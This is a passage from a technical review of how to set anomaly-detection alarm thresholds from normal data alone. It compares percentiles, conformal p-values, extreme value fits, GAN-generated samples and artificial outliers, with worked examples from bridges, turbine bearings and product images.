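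They made the change because any method of tuning a threshold can bias the results, and a simple rule is enough if the scores separate normal from damaged states well. They attribute some of the rule's false alarms on the Yellow Frame to a poorly placed threshold. On Z24, the longer windows in this study left only about 13 normal windows to set the threshold and 3 to test it for false alarms. Thirteen windows are far too few to measure a rate of 0.135% directly, so the rule depends on the scores following a bell curve, much as the earlier method depended on the generator.

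## Thresholds set on real normal data alone

The alternative to generated samples is to hold back some of the real normal data, score it, and set the threshold from those scores. This needs no second model, so a generator is worth training only if it produces a better threshold. The usual procedures are the empirical percentile, the conformal p-value and the peaks-over-threshold fit. Each sets the threshold to target a chosen false alarm rate, but the miss rate remains unknown.

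### The empirical percentile

If an engineer has 1,000 held-back scores and will accept false alarms on 1% of normal observations, they sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the 990th, which leaves ten above it.

The held-back observations have to be new to the detector. Cools, Stassin and Mahmoudi found in *The Threshold Paradox* (2026) that some detectors give their own training data unusually low scores. PatchCore, for example, stores features of flawless training images and scores a new image by its distance from the closest stored features. Because the training images' features are already stored, these images score lower than new flawless ones, and a threshold based on their scores flags many good products.

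The data must also be clean. Some researchers use the highest validation score as the threshold, and *DQS* notes that an unnoticed anomaly in the validation data can push that threshold too high. If the five highest scores in the sample come from unnoticed failures, a later failure of the same kind has only a one-in-six chance of raising an alarm, because it must outscore all five.

### Conformal p-values

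Conformal methods refine the percentile so that it comes with a provable error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study their use in anomaly detection. The engineer again needs n held-back normal scores, known as calibration scores. For a new observation x with score s(x), the conformal p-value is:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

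The detector raises an alarm if p(x) is at most α, the target false alarm rate. With 100 calibration scores and α = 5%, this happens when no more than four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, and the expected false alarm rate is 5/101, or 4.95%. A plain 95th percentile would set the threshold at the sixth-highest score, and the expected rate would be 6/101, or 5.94%.

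The threshold guarantees that a new normal observation raises a false alarm with probability at most α. When the observation's score is ranked with the n calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks. An alarm requires one of the top α(n + 1) ranks, which has probability at most α. The bound holds for any distribution and any detector, although a poor detector will miss more failures.

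The condition is exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration and new observations is equally likely. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy it. Seasonal changes in vibration between calibration in July and testing in January violate it, as does machine wear.

*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) describes a check on whether chest X-rays are genuine, with a threshold calibrated on 3,000 real images from one collection to give a 5% false alarm rate. The paper limits this guarantee to further genuine images from the same source, so it doesn't cover other hospitals' collections or images processed afterwards.

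Hidden anomalies in the calibration data violate the condition too. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that they usually make the detector flag too few points, with a false alarm rate well below the target. If the hidden anomalies score lower than normal data, the false alarm rate can exceed the target.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, so it may not hold for the single set they have. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every later p-value tends to be too small, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates. Bates and colleagues found in experiments that a large share of users with unlucky calibration sets would get systematically invalid results. They offer adjusted p-values valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets, though the adjustment sometimes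 leads to more missed anomalies.

The shared calibration set also matters when an engineer pools many observations into one alarm. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes that they are independent, but p-values computed from the same calibration set are not. Bates and colleagues proved that with three times as many new observations as calibration scores, a pooled test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 20.5% in large samples. An adjusted cutoff corrects this.

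### How many normal scores a low false alarm rate needs

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new score is higher than every calibration score. With 100 calibration scores it is 0.99%, so a detector with a lower target can never raise an alarm, however strange the observation. The bridge experiments use a target of 0.135%, which requires n + 1 to be at least 1/0.00135, so n must be at least 740.

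Even with 740 scores, the threshold is just the highest one, and its real false alarm rate depends heavily on luck. With n scores, the chance that the real rate exceeds r is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 740, there is a 37% chance that it exceeds the target of 0.135%, and a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.40%, about three times the target. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, the engineer needs 2,218 scores.

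| Target false alarm rate | Scores needed to meet it on average | Scores needed for 95% confidence | Time to collect the larger sample at one score an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 2.5 days |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 12 days |
| 0.135% | 740 | 2,218 | 3 months |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 | 3.4 years |

These numbers are not hard to reach for many machines. Three months is a reasonable period for collecting hourly readings when commissioning a turbine, though readings from three summer months would be a poor guide to winter operation. Data are scarce where each observation is expensive, or where the owner wants alarms from the first day.

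### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory can get below the 1/(n + 1) limit. After the North Sea flood of 1953, statisticians used it to estimate the probability of waves higher than any on record, in order to decide how high the Dutch dikes should be. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues use the same mathematics to set alarm thresholds in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (2017).

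The method relies on a theorem that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high value t approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the rest of the data look like. This distribution has a scale parameter σ and a shape parameter γ. A positive γ means a heavy tail, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative γ means that the scores have an upper limit.

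The engineer picks a starting value t, such as a high percentile of the scores, and records by how much each of the N scores above it exceeds t. A maximum-likelihood fit to these excesses gives σ and γ. For n scores in total and a target false alarm rate q, the alarm threshold is then:

T = t + (σ/γ) × [ (qn/N)^(−γ) − 1 ]

If γ is zero, this becomes T = t + σ ln(N/(qn)).

Unlike a percentile, the formula gives a finite threshold for any q, but its accuracy depends on how far it extrapolates. Suppose 100 normal scores follow N(0,1) and the target false-alarm rate is 0.135%, so the correct threshold is 3. Ten scores lie above t = 1.28, by 0.47 on average. An exponential tail (shape γ = 0) gives a threshold of 3.32. With the same average excess, γ = 0.2 gives 3.87 and γ = −0.2 gives 2.92. Ten excesses are too few to tell which shape is right, because the standard error of γ is about 0.3. If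 failures score N(3,1), the miss rate is 47% at the lowest of these thresholds and 81% at the highest.

With 1,000 scores, 20 of them above t = 2.05, the same three shapes give thresholds between 2.97 and 3.10. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but 1,000 scores are also enough to set the threshold directly from a percentile. The fit is then mainly useful for reducing the effect of chance in the highest few scores, or for setting a threshold at a somewhat lower false-alarm rate, such as 0.05%.

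Choosing t is also hard because of a trade-off described in *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021). A high t leaves few excesses and a noisy fit, while a low t includes ordinary observations that don't belong to the tail.

Siffer and colleagues turned the fit into a streaming detector called SPOT, which calibrates on roughly the first 1,000 values. It then raises an alarm for any value above T and leaves that value out of the model. If a value falls between t and T, SPOT adds it to the excesses and refits the tail. This lets the threshold improve as more data arrive, but a threshold that starts too low may stay too low, because SPOT discards the normal values that would have raised it.

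SPOT also assumes that the distribution doesn't change. A variant, DSPOT, uses each value's distance from a local average, so it can follow slow drift. But like the rescaled bridge thresholds, it may also adapt to slow damage.

### What a generator can add to 100 observations

Now suppose the engineer has only 100 normal observations, trains a GAN on them and draws a million samples. Every sample is computed from those 100 observations and some random numbers, so the million samples contain no further evidence about the system. The 99.865th percentile of their scores depends on how the network fills the region beyond the highest real scores. That in turn depends on the network's architecture, the length of training and the random starting weights, which therefore act as unintended assumptions about the tail.

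A generator pretrained on other data, such as measurements from many similar turbines or millions of photographs, does add outside observations, but these may not resemble the system being monitored.

The best argument for generated samples is that assumptions about the data can be useful. Siffer and colleagues make this argument for extreme value theory, which they describe as a way to "regularize" the distribution. In a simpler case, if normal scores follow a bell curve, the engineer can set the threshold at the mean plus three standard deviations. With 100 observations, that estimate has a standard error of about 0.23 standard deviations, so the real false alarm rate will usually fall between 0.06% and 0.29%. Counting how many of the same observations exceed a threshold, without assuming a distribution, could not get the rate below 0.99%.

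The benefit depends on the assumption being roughly right. Suppose the scores instead follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. This distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has heavier tails, so the same rule gives a false alarm rate of 0.59%, more than four times the target. A hundred observations would often be too few to reveal the difference.

A GAN could in principle smooth the tail usefully, but its assumption about the tail is hard to inspect. A Pareto fit captures its assumption in one parameter, and an engineer can use that parameter's standard error to judge when to distrust the fit. A GAN has no such parameter, and its training objective gives the tail almost no weight. Anyone who prefers the GAN should have to show that its tail is more accurate than the Pareto fit's.

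### Synthetic data inside conformal methods

Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, try to use synthetic data without assuming it is accurate. They combine a few real calibration scores with many synthetic ones to build prediction sets, which list the plausible labels for an image. Leaving out the true label is equivalent to a false alarm in anomaly detection.

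For each rank a new score could take among the real scores, the method computes a window of synthetic scores. If real and synthetic data had the same distribution, a score of that rank would probably fall inside the window. The method moves the new score to a nearby synthetic score within the window for its rank, then applies the ordinary conformal rule to the synthetic scores. The threshold is in effect a percentile of the synthetic scores, but certain real scores limit how low or high it can go.

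One experiment used 15 real images and 1,000 from the image generator Stable Diffusion, with a target error rate of 5%. For these sizes and the researchers' settings, the formulas set the threshold at the synthetic percentile or the highest real score, whichever is higher. The error rate can't exceed 1/16, or 6.25%, however bad the synthetic images are. But the threshold has no upper limit, so in anomaly detection, synthetic scores that run too high would still cause misses.

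With real images alone, the prediction sets had to include all 30 labels, because a 5% target requires at least 19 scores and only 15 were available. Synthetic images alone missed the target for some classes. Combining real and synthetic images kept the results within the method's guaranteed limits and produced smaller sets.

A follow-up, *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025), extends the idea to other statistical tests, including anomaly detection. The user chooses a target error rate α and an extra tolerance ε. The detector raises an alarm in either of two cases:

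- The real calibration data alone justify an alarm at α.
- The real data alone justify one at the looser rate α + ε, and the pooled real and synthetic data justify one at α.

The false alarm rate can't exceed α + ε, whatever the synthetic data look like. Bashari and colleagues call ε the "admission cost" of using synthetic data. They also proved that a method needs some such allowance to gain much from synthetic data, because for any method that guarantees α for every possible synthetic dataset, some method that ignores the synthetic data can do essentially as well.

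The anomaly tests used 40 clean observations, with α = 2% and ε = 1%, on space shuttle, credit card and network intrusion data. The "synthetic" data were real, unlabelled records from which a model had removed the most suspicious ones. The method caught substantially more anomalies than the real-only test and kept its error rate close to 2%. But with 40 scores the smallest possible p-value is 2.44%, so a test on those scores alone can't raise any alarms at 2%. The method could raise alarms only because ε loosened the threshold on real data to 3%. The additional records were useful, but they could only cancel some of those alarms.

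The same arithmetic limits these methods at a target of 0.135%. With 100 real scores, the 2025 window method either never raises an alarm or guarantees 0.99% at best, depending on its settings. The follow-up method needs α + ε to be at least 0.99%, more than seven times the target. If the engineer sets ε to half of α, one of the values Bashari and colleagues suggest, the number of real observations required falls from 740 to 493. Synthetic data can reduce the real data needed by about a third in this case, but the guarantee is weaker.

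The experiments also show why the caution is necessary. Pictures of Siberian huskies from FLUX, another image generator, looked realistic, but calibrating on them alone gave about 60% coverage instead of the target 95% (an error rate of about 40% instead of 5%).

### Thresholds chosen with labelled failures

Much of the published evidence on anomaly detectors comes from thresholds that researchers chose with labelled anomalies, which makes it hard to tell how normal-only thresholds perform in practice. Cools and colleagues measured the difference on MVTec AD, a standard collection of product images in 15 categories. Dinomaly, a leading detector, was 98% accurate with a threshold tuned on the labelled test images, but only 79% accurate with one set at the 97.5th percentile of a smoothed distribution of normal training scores.

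It still caught almost every defect, so the lost accuracy came from false alarms. The published accuracy, recall (the share of defects caught) and F1 score together imply that it flagged well over half of the flawless test images, when the target was 2.5%. The likely cause is the mismatch described earlier, because Dinomaly also scored its training images lower than new flawless ones. Cools and colleagues modified the detector to reduce this mismatch and reached 95% accuracy with a threshold set on normal data alone. Real normal data can therefore produce a very bad threshold, but testing it on new normal images would reveal the problem.

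They also tuned thresholds on incomplete sets of labelled failures. Thresholds tuned on only 10% of the known defects missed 30 of 92 defects in leather and 58 of 119 in screws. When they left two related kinds of surface damage out of the tuning data for tiles, the threshold missed 28 of the 30 defects of those kinds, compared with none when both kinds were included. The tuning data were real defects, so a threshold tuned on even perfectly realistic synthetic anomalies could miss defects in the same way.

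In *From Patterns to Threats*, Ogunsusi (2023) trained a network-attack detector on normal traffic only, then chose the threshold with the best F1 score on validation data in which 27% of the records were attacks. The detector caught 73% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1.1%. An operator without attack records could not have found the threshold this way, but the 242,346 normal records in the validation data were enough to set almost any false alarm rate directly.

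*DQS* uses labels more honestly, by accounting for the effort of getting them. The program picks a few recordings whose scores differ as much as possible, and an expert labels them, up to ten at a time. On simulated data from a car's powertrain, thresholds chosen with these labels beat the highest-validation-score rule, even when the simulated expert made mistakes. The method suits an engineer whose unlabelled recordings probably contain some failures, but it can't help with a new bridge that has had none.

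*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles* (Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues, November 2026) shows how labels can enter work described as unsupervised. The study looks for badly inserted copper wires at SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Staff place the wires in the core by hand and later measure their radioactivity at 180 points to get a profile of the neutron flux. The researchers trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct normal data, and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score.

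The researchers write that labelled anomalies "do not exist for these measurements", but domain experts labelled all 92 operating cycles for each of four positions in the core. The experts looked at plots of the profiles and marked those that deviated from the rest, between 16 and 31 cycles per position. The researchers used these labels to select the training data, tune the networks and choose the threshold. For the threshold, they took whichever of the 90th to 99th percentiles of the normal errors gave the best F1 score on normal and abnormal cycles together.

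The labels are therefore expert judgments about the shape of a curve, not independent records of which wires were out of place. Kgolobe and colleagues acknowledge that some cases were unclear even to the experts, and suggest improving the labels with physics simulations. Even with the experts' help, the detectors caught only 50% to 73% of the abnormal profiles.

A threshold based only on normal data would have been hard to set here. After training, each position had ten normal cycles left, six for validation and four for testing. With ten scores, the lowest false alarm rate a threshold can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 scores, which would take roughly eight years to collect at one measurement per cycle of three to four weeks plus refueling.

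## Wind-turbine bearings: a threshold taken from the GAN itself

A wind turbine's generator shaft turns on bearings, and a bearing that fails unnoticed can cause serious damage. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A threshold self-setting condition monitoring scheme for wind turbine generator bearings*, proposed a monitor that gets its threshold from a GAN. They object that with the usual autoencoder-based monitors, engineers must set the threshold from experience or by one of several formulas, and that a poor choice can lead to misdiagnosis.

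Chen and colleagues' monitor uses a deep convolutional GAN, whose networks are of a type common in image recognition. They set the threshold automatically from the generator's output. They also use that output in what they call a sample discrepancy analysis, which measures the severity of a bearing fault. They tested the method on turbine data from the Lu Nan wind farm in China and report that it was effective.

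The bridge monitor's designers also took their threshold from generated samples, but they first chose a false alarm rate. Chen and colleagues argue that training towards the Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve its result by changing alone, produces consistent "self-defined evaluators" without human intervention.

The argument has some merit, because at the ideal equilibrium the generator reproduces the normal data exactly, no matter who trains it. But someone still has to choose whether to set the threshold at the 99th percentile, the maximum or some other point, and that choice fixes the false alarm rate. The equilibrium also doesn't determine how failures are treated, as a short derivation shows.

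### The ideal discriminator

The training objective V averages over real observations and generated samples. As an integral over all possible observations x, with p for the density of the normal data and g for that of the generated data, it is:

V(D, G) = ∫ [ p(x) log D(x) + g(x) log(1 − D(x)) ] dx

For a fixed generator, the best discriminator makes the bracket as large as possible at each x separately. The slope of the bracket with respect to D(x) is p(x)/D(x) − g(x)/(1 − D(x)). It is positive for small D(x), negative for large D(x), and zero at:

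D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x))

At the ideal equilibrium g = p, so D(x) = 1/2 wherever normal data occur. Where neither normal data nor generated samples occur, both densities are zero, so the bracket is zero whatever the discriminator outputs. The proof by Goodfellow and colleagues leaves the discriminator undefined there. Failures may lie in that region, so this is a serious problem for anomaly detection, though not for generating pictures.

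Two discriminators can both output 0.5 on recordings of healthy bearings but differ on recordings of a cracked bearing, where one outputs 0.01 and the other 0.99. Both have the same V, −log 4 or about −1.39, because training includes no cracked bearings. With the bridge monitor's score, −log₁₀ D(x), healthy recordings score 0.30, while cracked bearings score 2 with the first discriminator and 0.004 with the second. A threshold just above 0.30 raises no false alarms with either discriminator, but it detects every crack with the first and none with the second. An operator with only healthy data can't tell which discriminator they have.

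Real sensor readings rarely have a sharp cutoff, so small errors in the generator's tail also matter. Suppose a reading follows N(0,1) on healthy bearings and is usually around 4 on failing ones. The table gives the ideal discriminator's output for three generators, all centered on 0 but with different standard deviations.

| Standard deviation of generated readings | Output at a reading of 0 | Output at a reading of 4 |
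|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% real | 98.6% real |
| 1 (exact match) | 50% real | 50% real |
| 1.5 | 60% real | 1.7% real |

If the generator varies too little, as it does after mode collapse, the discriminator ranks readings backwards. It rates the extreme reading as almost certainly real because generated readings are even rarer there than healthy ones. The discriminator rates the extreme reading as suspicious only if the generator varies too much. A percentile of that generator's samples would put the threshold too high, so the discriminator and the percentile need different generators.

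### Does training reach an equilibrium?

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, illustrates this with a game in which one player chooses x to make the product xy small and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0, but if both players adjust by small gradient steps, they circle around it. With a step size of 0.1, each step takes them 0.5% further away, so after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they began.

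There may also be no equilibrium to find. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, proved that none exists for several types of GAN in a simple case, where the data follow a bell curve and the generator can only produce a narrower one. As the first row of the table shows, the best discriminator rates extreme values as real, so the generator can always gain by shifting its samples outwards, and the discriminator then has to change in response. Engineers commonly restrict what the generator can do in order to stabilize training.

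Farnia and Ozdaglar also trained three standard GANs on two image collections, handwritten digits and celebrity faces. After 200,000 rounds they froze each discriminator and trained the generator alone for another 10,000. If the networks had been at an equilibrium, training the generator alone could not have improved its objective. In all six experiments the objective improved quickly, while the generated pictures lost their quality. The networks had therefore produced good pictures without reaching an equilibrium, and the quality depended on both networks continuing to train.

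Farnia and Ozdaglar show that when the generator matches the data exactly, a constant discriminator is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. That discriminator is not a useful detector, because it gives a failing bearing the same score as a healthy one and has an AUROC of 0.5.

This last objection doesn't apply directly to Chen and colleagues, who take the threshold from the generator. A generator at the ideal equilibrium would give them as many synthetic normal samples as they wanted, which would help with the false alarm rate. But if training only circles an equilibrium, the generator can differ depending on when the engineer stops training, so a human choice can still affect the threshold even if nobody sets it by hand.

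### Fence GAN: generated samples at the edge of the normal data

One repair is to stop asking the generator to match the normal data. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, changed the training losses so that generated samples settle around the edge of the normal data, like a fence. The discriminator then has to learn where that edge is. (Researchers have used similar boundary samples to train classifiers.)

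The generator minimizes the sum of an encirclement loss and a dispersion loss:

(1/N) Σ log | α − D(G(zᵢ)) | + β / [ (1/N) Σ ‖ G(zᵢ) − μ ‖ ]

The first term is lowest when the discriminator scores every generated sample at α, a chosen value between 0 and 1. The loss rises for samples deep inside the normal data, which score above α, and for samples far outside it, which score below α. This term could still be at its lowest if all the samples gathered at one spot on the boundary, so the second term, weighted by β, decreases as the samples move away from their center, μ. This raises the loss for a single cluster but doesn't guarantee full coverage of the boundary, since two clusters on opposite sides of the normal data are also far from their common center.

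The discriminator minimizes:

(1/N) Σ [ −log D(xᵢ) − γ log(1 − D(G(zᵢ))) ]

The weight γ is at most 1. A low value penalizes the discriminator more for mistakes on real data than for mistakes on generated data, which makes it less likely to move its boundary into the normal data.

With this weight, the earlier derivation gives an ideal discriminator of p(x) / (p(x) + γg(x)). It equals α where generated samples are (1 − α)/(αγ) times as dense as normal data. This ratio is 90 for the settings Ngo and colleagues used on handwritten digits (α = γ = 0.1) and 2 for those they used on their other two datasets (α = γ = 0.5). α fixes the density ratio but not the false alarm rate, which also depends on the shape of the data. The same α could leave 0.1% or 10% of normal observations outside the fence.

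In a two-dimensional test, the generated points formed a tight ring around the data when the settings were well chosen. With other settings, they clumped together, mixed with the data or formed a loose ring farther away. An engineer can see which of these happened by plotting the points, but cannot do this for a bridge recording with 7,500 numbers. Tuning the settings for detection accuracy would require known failures.

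Ngo and colleagues then ran three benchmark tests. For each image collection, they treated one class as anomalous and the other nine as normal, and trained on 80% of the normal images:

- On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Fence GAN beat the other methods on all but one digit. The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines results over all thresholds.
- On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, it had the best AUROC for all but one class, and at least 60% for every class. Guessing gives 50%.
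- On KDD99, a collection of network connections, it reached a precision of 95.4%, a recall of 96.9% and an F1 score of 95%. The strongest earlier method in the comparison had an F1 score of 94%. The roles were reversed in this test, with attacks as the normal data, because they outnumber harmless connections in the collection.

These were strong results for 2019, but only the KDD99 figures involve a threshold, and the paper gives no rule for choosing it. Anomalies made up more than a third of the images in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, which makes high precision much easier to achieve than on turbine data, where nearly every recording is normal.

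Using α as a ready-made threshold would have worked poorly on CIFAR-10. With ships as the anomaly and α = 0.5, the discriminator's outputs for generated images covered the whole range instead of settling at 0.5. The outputs for ships peaked at 0.3 and 1.0, so an alarm for anything below 0.5 would miss the ships near 1.0. Airplanes, which counted as normal, had a slightly lower average output than ships (0.505 against 0.521). Ngo and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the two classes look alike, but a threshold can't separate them if their scores overlap that much.

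### ALGAN: pseudo-anomalies from unusual latent variables

Murase and Fukumizu (2022), in *ALGAN*, changed the generator's input but not its objective. A standard GAN draws the latent variable from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. ALGAN trains its generator this way too, but also feeds the same generator latent variables drawn with a standard deviation of 4. It uses the resulting pseudo-anomalies only to train the discriminator, which must label them as fake.

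In ALGAN the latent variable is a list of 100 numbers. When the numbers are drawn with a standard deviation of 1, the list's magnitude (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) is nearly always between 8 and 12. With a standard deviation of 4, it is around 40. The two ranges practically never overlap, so the generator has to extrapolate from the inputs it was trained on. For product images, the output looks like a slightly degraded version of a flawless product. ALGAN deliberately produces the kind of odd samples from rarely used latent variables that the bridge researchers had to filter out.

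The discriminator also trains on stored samples from earlier in training, which should be cruder than current ones. In the standard settings, 75% of the weight on generated data goes to samples from ordinary latent variables and 25% to samples from widened ones. In each group, a quarter of the weight goes to stored samples.

To see what the pseudo-anomalies change, suppose the generator matches the normal data perfectly, the stored samples resemble current ones, and the pseudo-anomalies lie entirely outside the normal data. The ideal discriminator then outputs 1/(1 + 0.75), or 0.57, on normal data and 0 on pseudo-anomalies. In a standard GAN, it would output 0.5 on normal data, and its output elsewhere would be undetermined. ALGAN therefore creates a gap in which to put a threshold, but it determines the output only where pseudo-anomalies fall. If a sensor freezes and sends a flat line, the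 signal may resemble neither healthy vibration nor a distorted version of it, in which case the theory doesn't determine its score.

Murase and Fukumizu tested the method on the product images of MVTec AD. A version that works directly on images had an average AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.793 for the best of three other GAN-based detectors. The average was 0.643 without either kind of pseudo-anomaly, 0.761 with only stored samples, and 0.779 with only widened latent variables. PatchCore, the detector that stores features of flawless images, reached 0.991 using a network pretrained on other photographs. ALGAN's main advantage was speed, at about 11 milliseconds per image compared with 279 for PatchCore.

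The AUROC depends on the amount of widening. On images of bottles, it was 0.859 with a standard deviation of 2, peaked at 0.948 with 4, and fell to 0.917 with 8. The balance between the kinds of generated data has a larger effect, as some settings reduced the AUROC to about 0.66. An engineer without real defects could not find the best values. They could reuse the published ones, but would have to assume that values that work for images of bottles also work for bearings.

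Real defects also influenced the main results, although the discriminator never trained on them. Murase and Fukumizu set aside half of the test images, including some with defects, as a validation set. They measured the AUROC on this set every eight epochs and kept the version of the discriminator that scored highest.

ALGAN doesn't set a threshold. Murase and Fukumizu leave it to the user because how serious each kind of mistake is depends on the application. A threshold midway between the scores of normal data and those of pseudo-anomalies would probably be too high. The discriminator was trained to reject pseudo-anomalies, so it probably scores them as more anomalous than real defects of similar size. In a robustness test, the detector flagged every pseudo-anomaly made with standard deviations of 5 to 8 and every picture with a recolored patch covering 20% to 30% of the image, but most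 real defects are harder to see than these.

### Updating the threshold as real faults arrive

A machine without failure data usually doesn't stay that way. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Anomaly Detection and Evaluation of Rotating Machinery*, designed a GAN-based monitor, the data-accumulation-aware GAN, to change its methods as faults accumulate. It has three stages:

1. With no faults on record, the GAN trains on normal data alone, and the operator raises the threshold until the false alarm rate is close to zero.
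2. After a few faults, the operator resets the threshold to the value that minimizes the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate on labelled validation data.
3. With many labelled faults, the monitor also estimates the type and severity of a new one by comparing its distribution of anomaly scores with those of known faults.

The detector's generator compresses a recording into a short code, reconstructs the recording from that code, and compresses the reconstruction again. The anomaly score is the difference between the two codes. Training on normal data makes this difference small for normal recordings, and it should be larger for unfamiliar ones. Because the score isn't the discriminator's output, the detector avoids the problem of a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere.

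The first stage effectively sets a threshold on real normal data, with no clear point at which to stop raising it. Once the threshold exceeds every recorded normal score, raising it further leaves the observed false alarm rate at zero while more failures go undetected.

The second-stage rule is simple, but it weights the two error rates equally, no matter how rare faults are or how serious each kind of mistake is. In the running example, it sets the threshold at the midpoint, 1.5, even if the operator would prefer a threshold of 3, which gives far fewer false alarms.

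The rule can also be erratic when there are few faults. If the validation data include five faults, catching one more reduces the measured miss rate by 20 percentage points. The rule will therefore select a threshold that catches one more fault even if this raises the false alarm rate by almost 20 points, which is up to about 1,750 extra false alarms a year on a sensor with one score an hour. It would be safer to cap the false alarm rate using normal data, and use the first few faults to check whether the threshold under that cap catches them.

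Hu and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated gearbox of a kind common in helicopters. They simulated broken teeth on two gears at ten levels of severity, starting with the loss of 10% of a tooth's width. The detector made no mistakes on 2,400 fault samples and 120 normal ones. With so few normal samples, however, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.5% (at 95% confidence). Each sample lasts a tenth of a second, so at that rate a monitor that judged each sample separately could raise about 20,000 false alarms a day.

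Hu and colleagues also used real recordings from a bearing test rig at Case Western Reserve University, with faults 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches across. The average accuracy over three speeds was 99.83%. The weakest result, 95.5%, was for 0.014-inch faults on the rolling balls at the highest speed. They caution that lenient ways of dividing these recordings into training and test data can inflate results, and they plan stricter tests.

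Hu and colleagues don't report how far the threshold moved when faults arrived, or compare accuracy before and after the update. They plot both error rates against the threshold, and for the gearbox they divide each score by the chosen threshold, so the cutoff is always 1. They chose the threshold behind the perfect gearbox result using labelled faults of the same kinds as those in the test, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works in the first stage, when the operator has no labelled faults.

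The bearing recordings also show that a larger departure from normal data doesn't always mean a worse fault, so severity measures like the one for the wind turbines can mislead. Scores often rose with the size of the fault, but at one position on the outer ring the 0.014-inch faults broke the pattern with lower scores. Hu and colleagues can handle such exceptions in the third stage by matching a new fault to labelled examples, but an operator who has never seen a failure has no such examples.

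## Artificial outliers made without a trained generator

Long before GANs existed, researchers made synthetic anomalies with little more than a random number generator. These methods need no training, and what they measure is easy to work out because the engineer chooses the distribution of the outliers.

*Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* (Tax and Duin, 2001) uses artificial outliers to tune the support vector data description (SVDD), a detector trained only on normal data. In its simplest form, the SVDD fits the smallest sphere that encloses the normal data, but leaves a few observations outside if that makes the sphere much smaller. An observation's distance from the center is its anomaly score, and the sphere's radius is the threshold. A kernel function lets the boundary bend to follow the shape of the data. The engineer has to choose how closely the boundary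 follows the data and how many training observations it may leave outside.

Minimizing false alarms can't settle both choices, because a detector that accepts everything has none. Tax and Duin therefore scatter artificial outliers uniformly in and around the normal data, and choose the settings that minimize:

Λ = λ × (estimated false alarm rate) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial outliers accepted)

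The weight λ is one half in most of the experiments. The second share estimates volume, although it resembles a miss rate. If the accepted region fills 5% of the space that contains the outliers, the detector will accept about 5% of them. This shows how tightly the boundary fits, but whether real failures fall inside it depends on where they occur.

### Volume and the real miss rate

Tax and Duin could compare the two because they also had real outliers. They took images made of two textures, trained the SVDD on 400 small patches of one texture, and tested whether it rejected patches of the other. Training and tuning used only the first texture and the artificial outliers.

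| Image | False alarm rate | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 9.9% | 98.9% |

The detector scored slightly better on image 3 than on image 2 when tested with artificial outliers, but it missed nearly all the real outliers in image 3. The normal texture in that image looks like scattered straws, and the outlier texture looks like shorter straws. In the measurements the detector used, the short straws formed a tight cluster inside the region of the long ones, so a tighter boundary around the long straws would hardly have helped.

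The accepted share also depends on how widely the engineer scatters the outliers. Suppose a sensor reading follows N(0,1) on a healthy machine and N(3,1) on a failing one. The detector raises an alarm if the reading is more than T from zero. The engineer knows only the healthy distribution and picks the T that minimizes the sum of the false alarm rate and the accepted share of uniform outliers.

| Range of the outliers | T | False alarm rate | Artificial outliers accepted | Real miss rate |
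|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to 4 | 1.52 | 12.8% | 38% | 7% |
| −10 to 10 | 2.04 | 4.2% | 20% | 17% |
| −100 to 100 | 2.96 | 0.31% | 3% | 48% |

The real miss rate rises from 7% in the first row to 48% in the last, even though the accepted share falls from 38% to 3%, which looks like a great improvement. The engineer indirectly chose a false alarm rate by choosing the range.

The volume is still useful for comparing detectors. If two detectors have the same false alarm rate on new normal data, the one that accepts fewer of the same artificial outliers has the tighter boundary. When there is no information about failures, it is sensible to prefer a tighter boundary.

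### Density level sets

An engineer can also train an ordinary classifier to separate the normal data from artificial outliers. Suppose there are n normal observations with density p(x) and m outliers with density u(x). Near a point x, the two groups occur in the ratio n·p(x) to m·u(x). The classifier that makes the fewest mistakes accepts x when the normal observations outnumber the outliers there, which means:

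p(x) / u(x) > m/n

If the outliers are uniform, u(x) is a constant, so the classifier accepts every point where the density of normal data exceeds a fixed level. These points form a density level set. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the idea that anomalies are "not concentrated" and show that finding a density level set can be treated as a classification problem. An engineer with no real anomalies can then use the classification error to measure how well a detector has found the level set.

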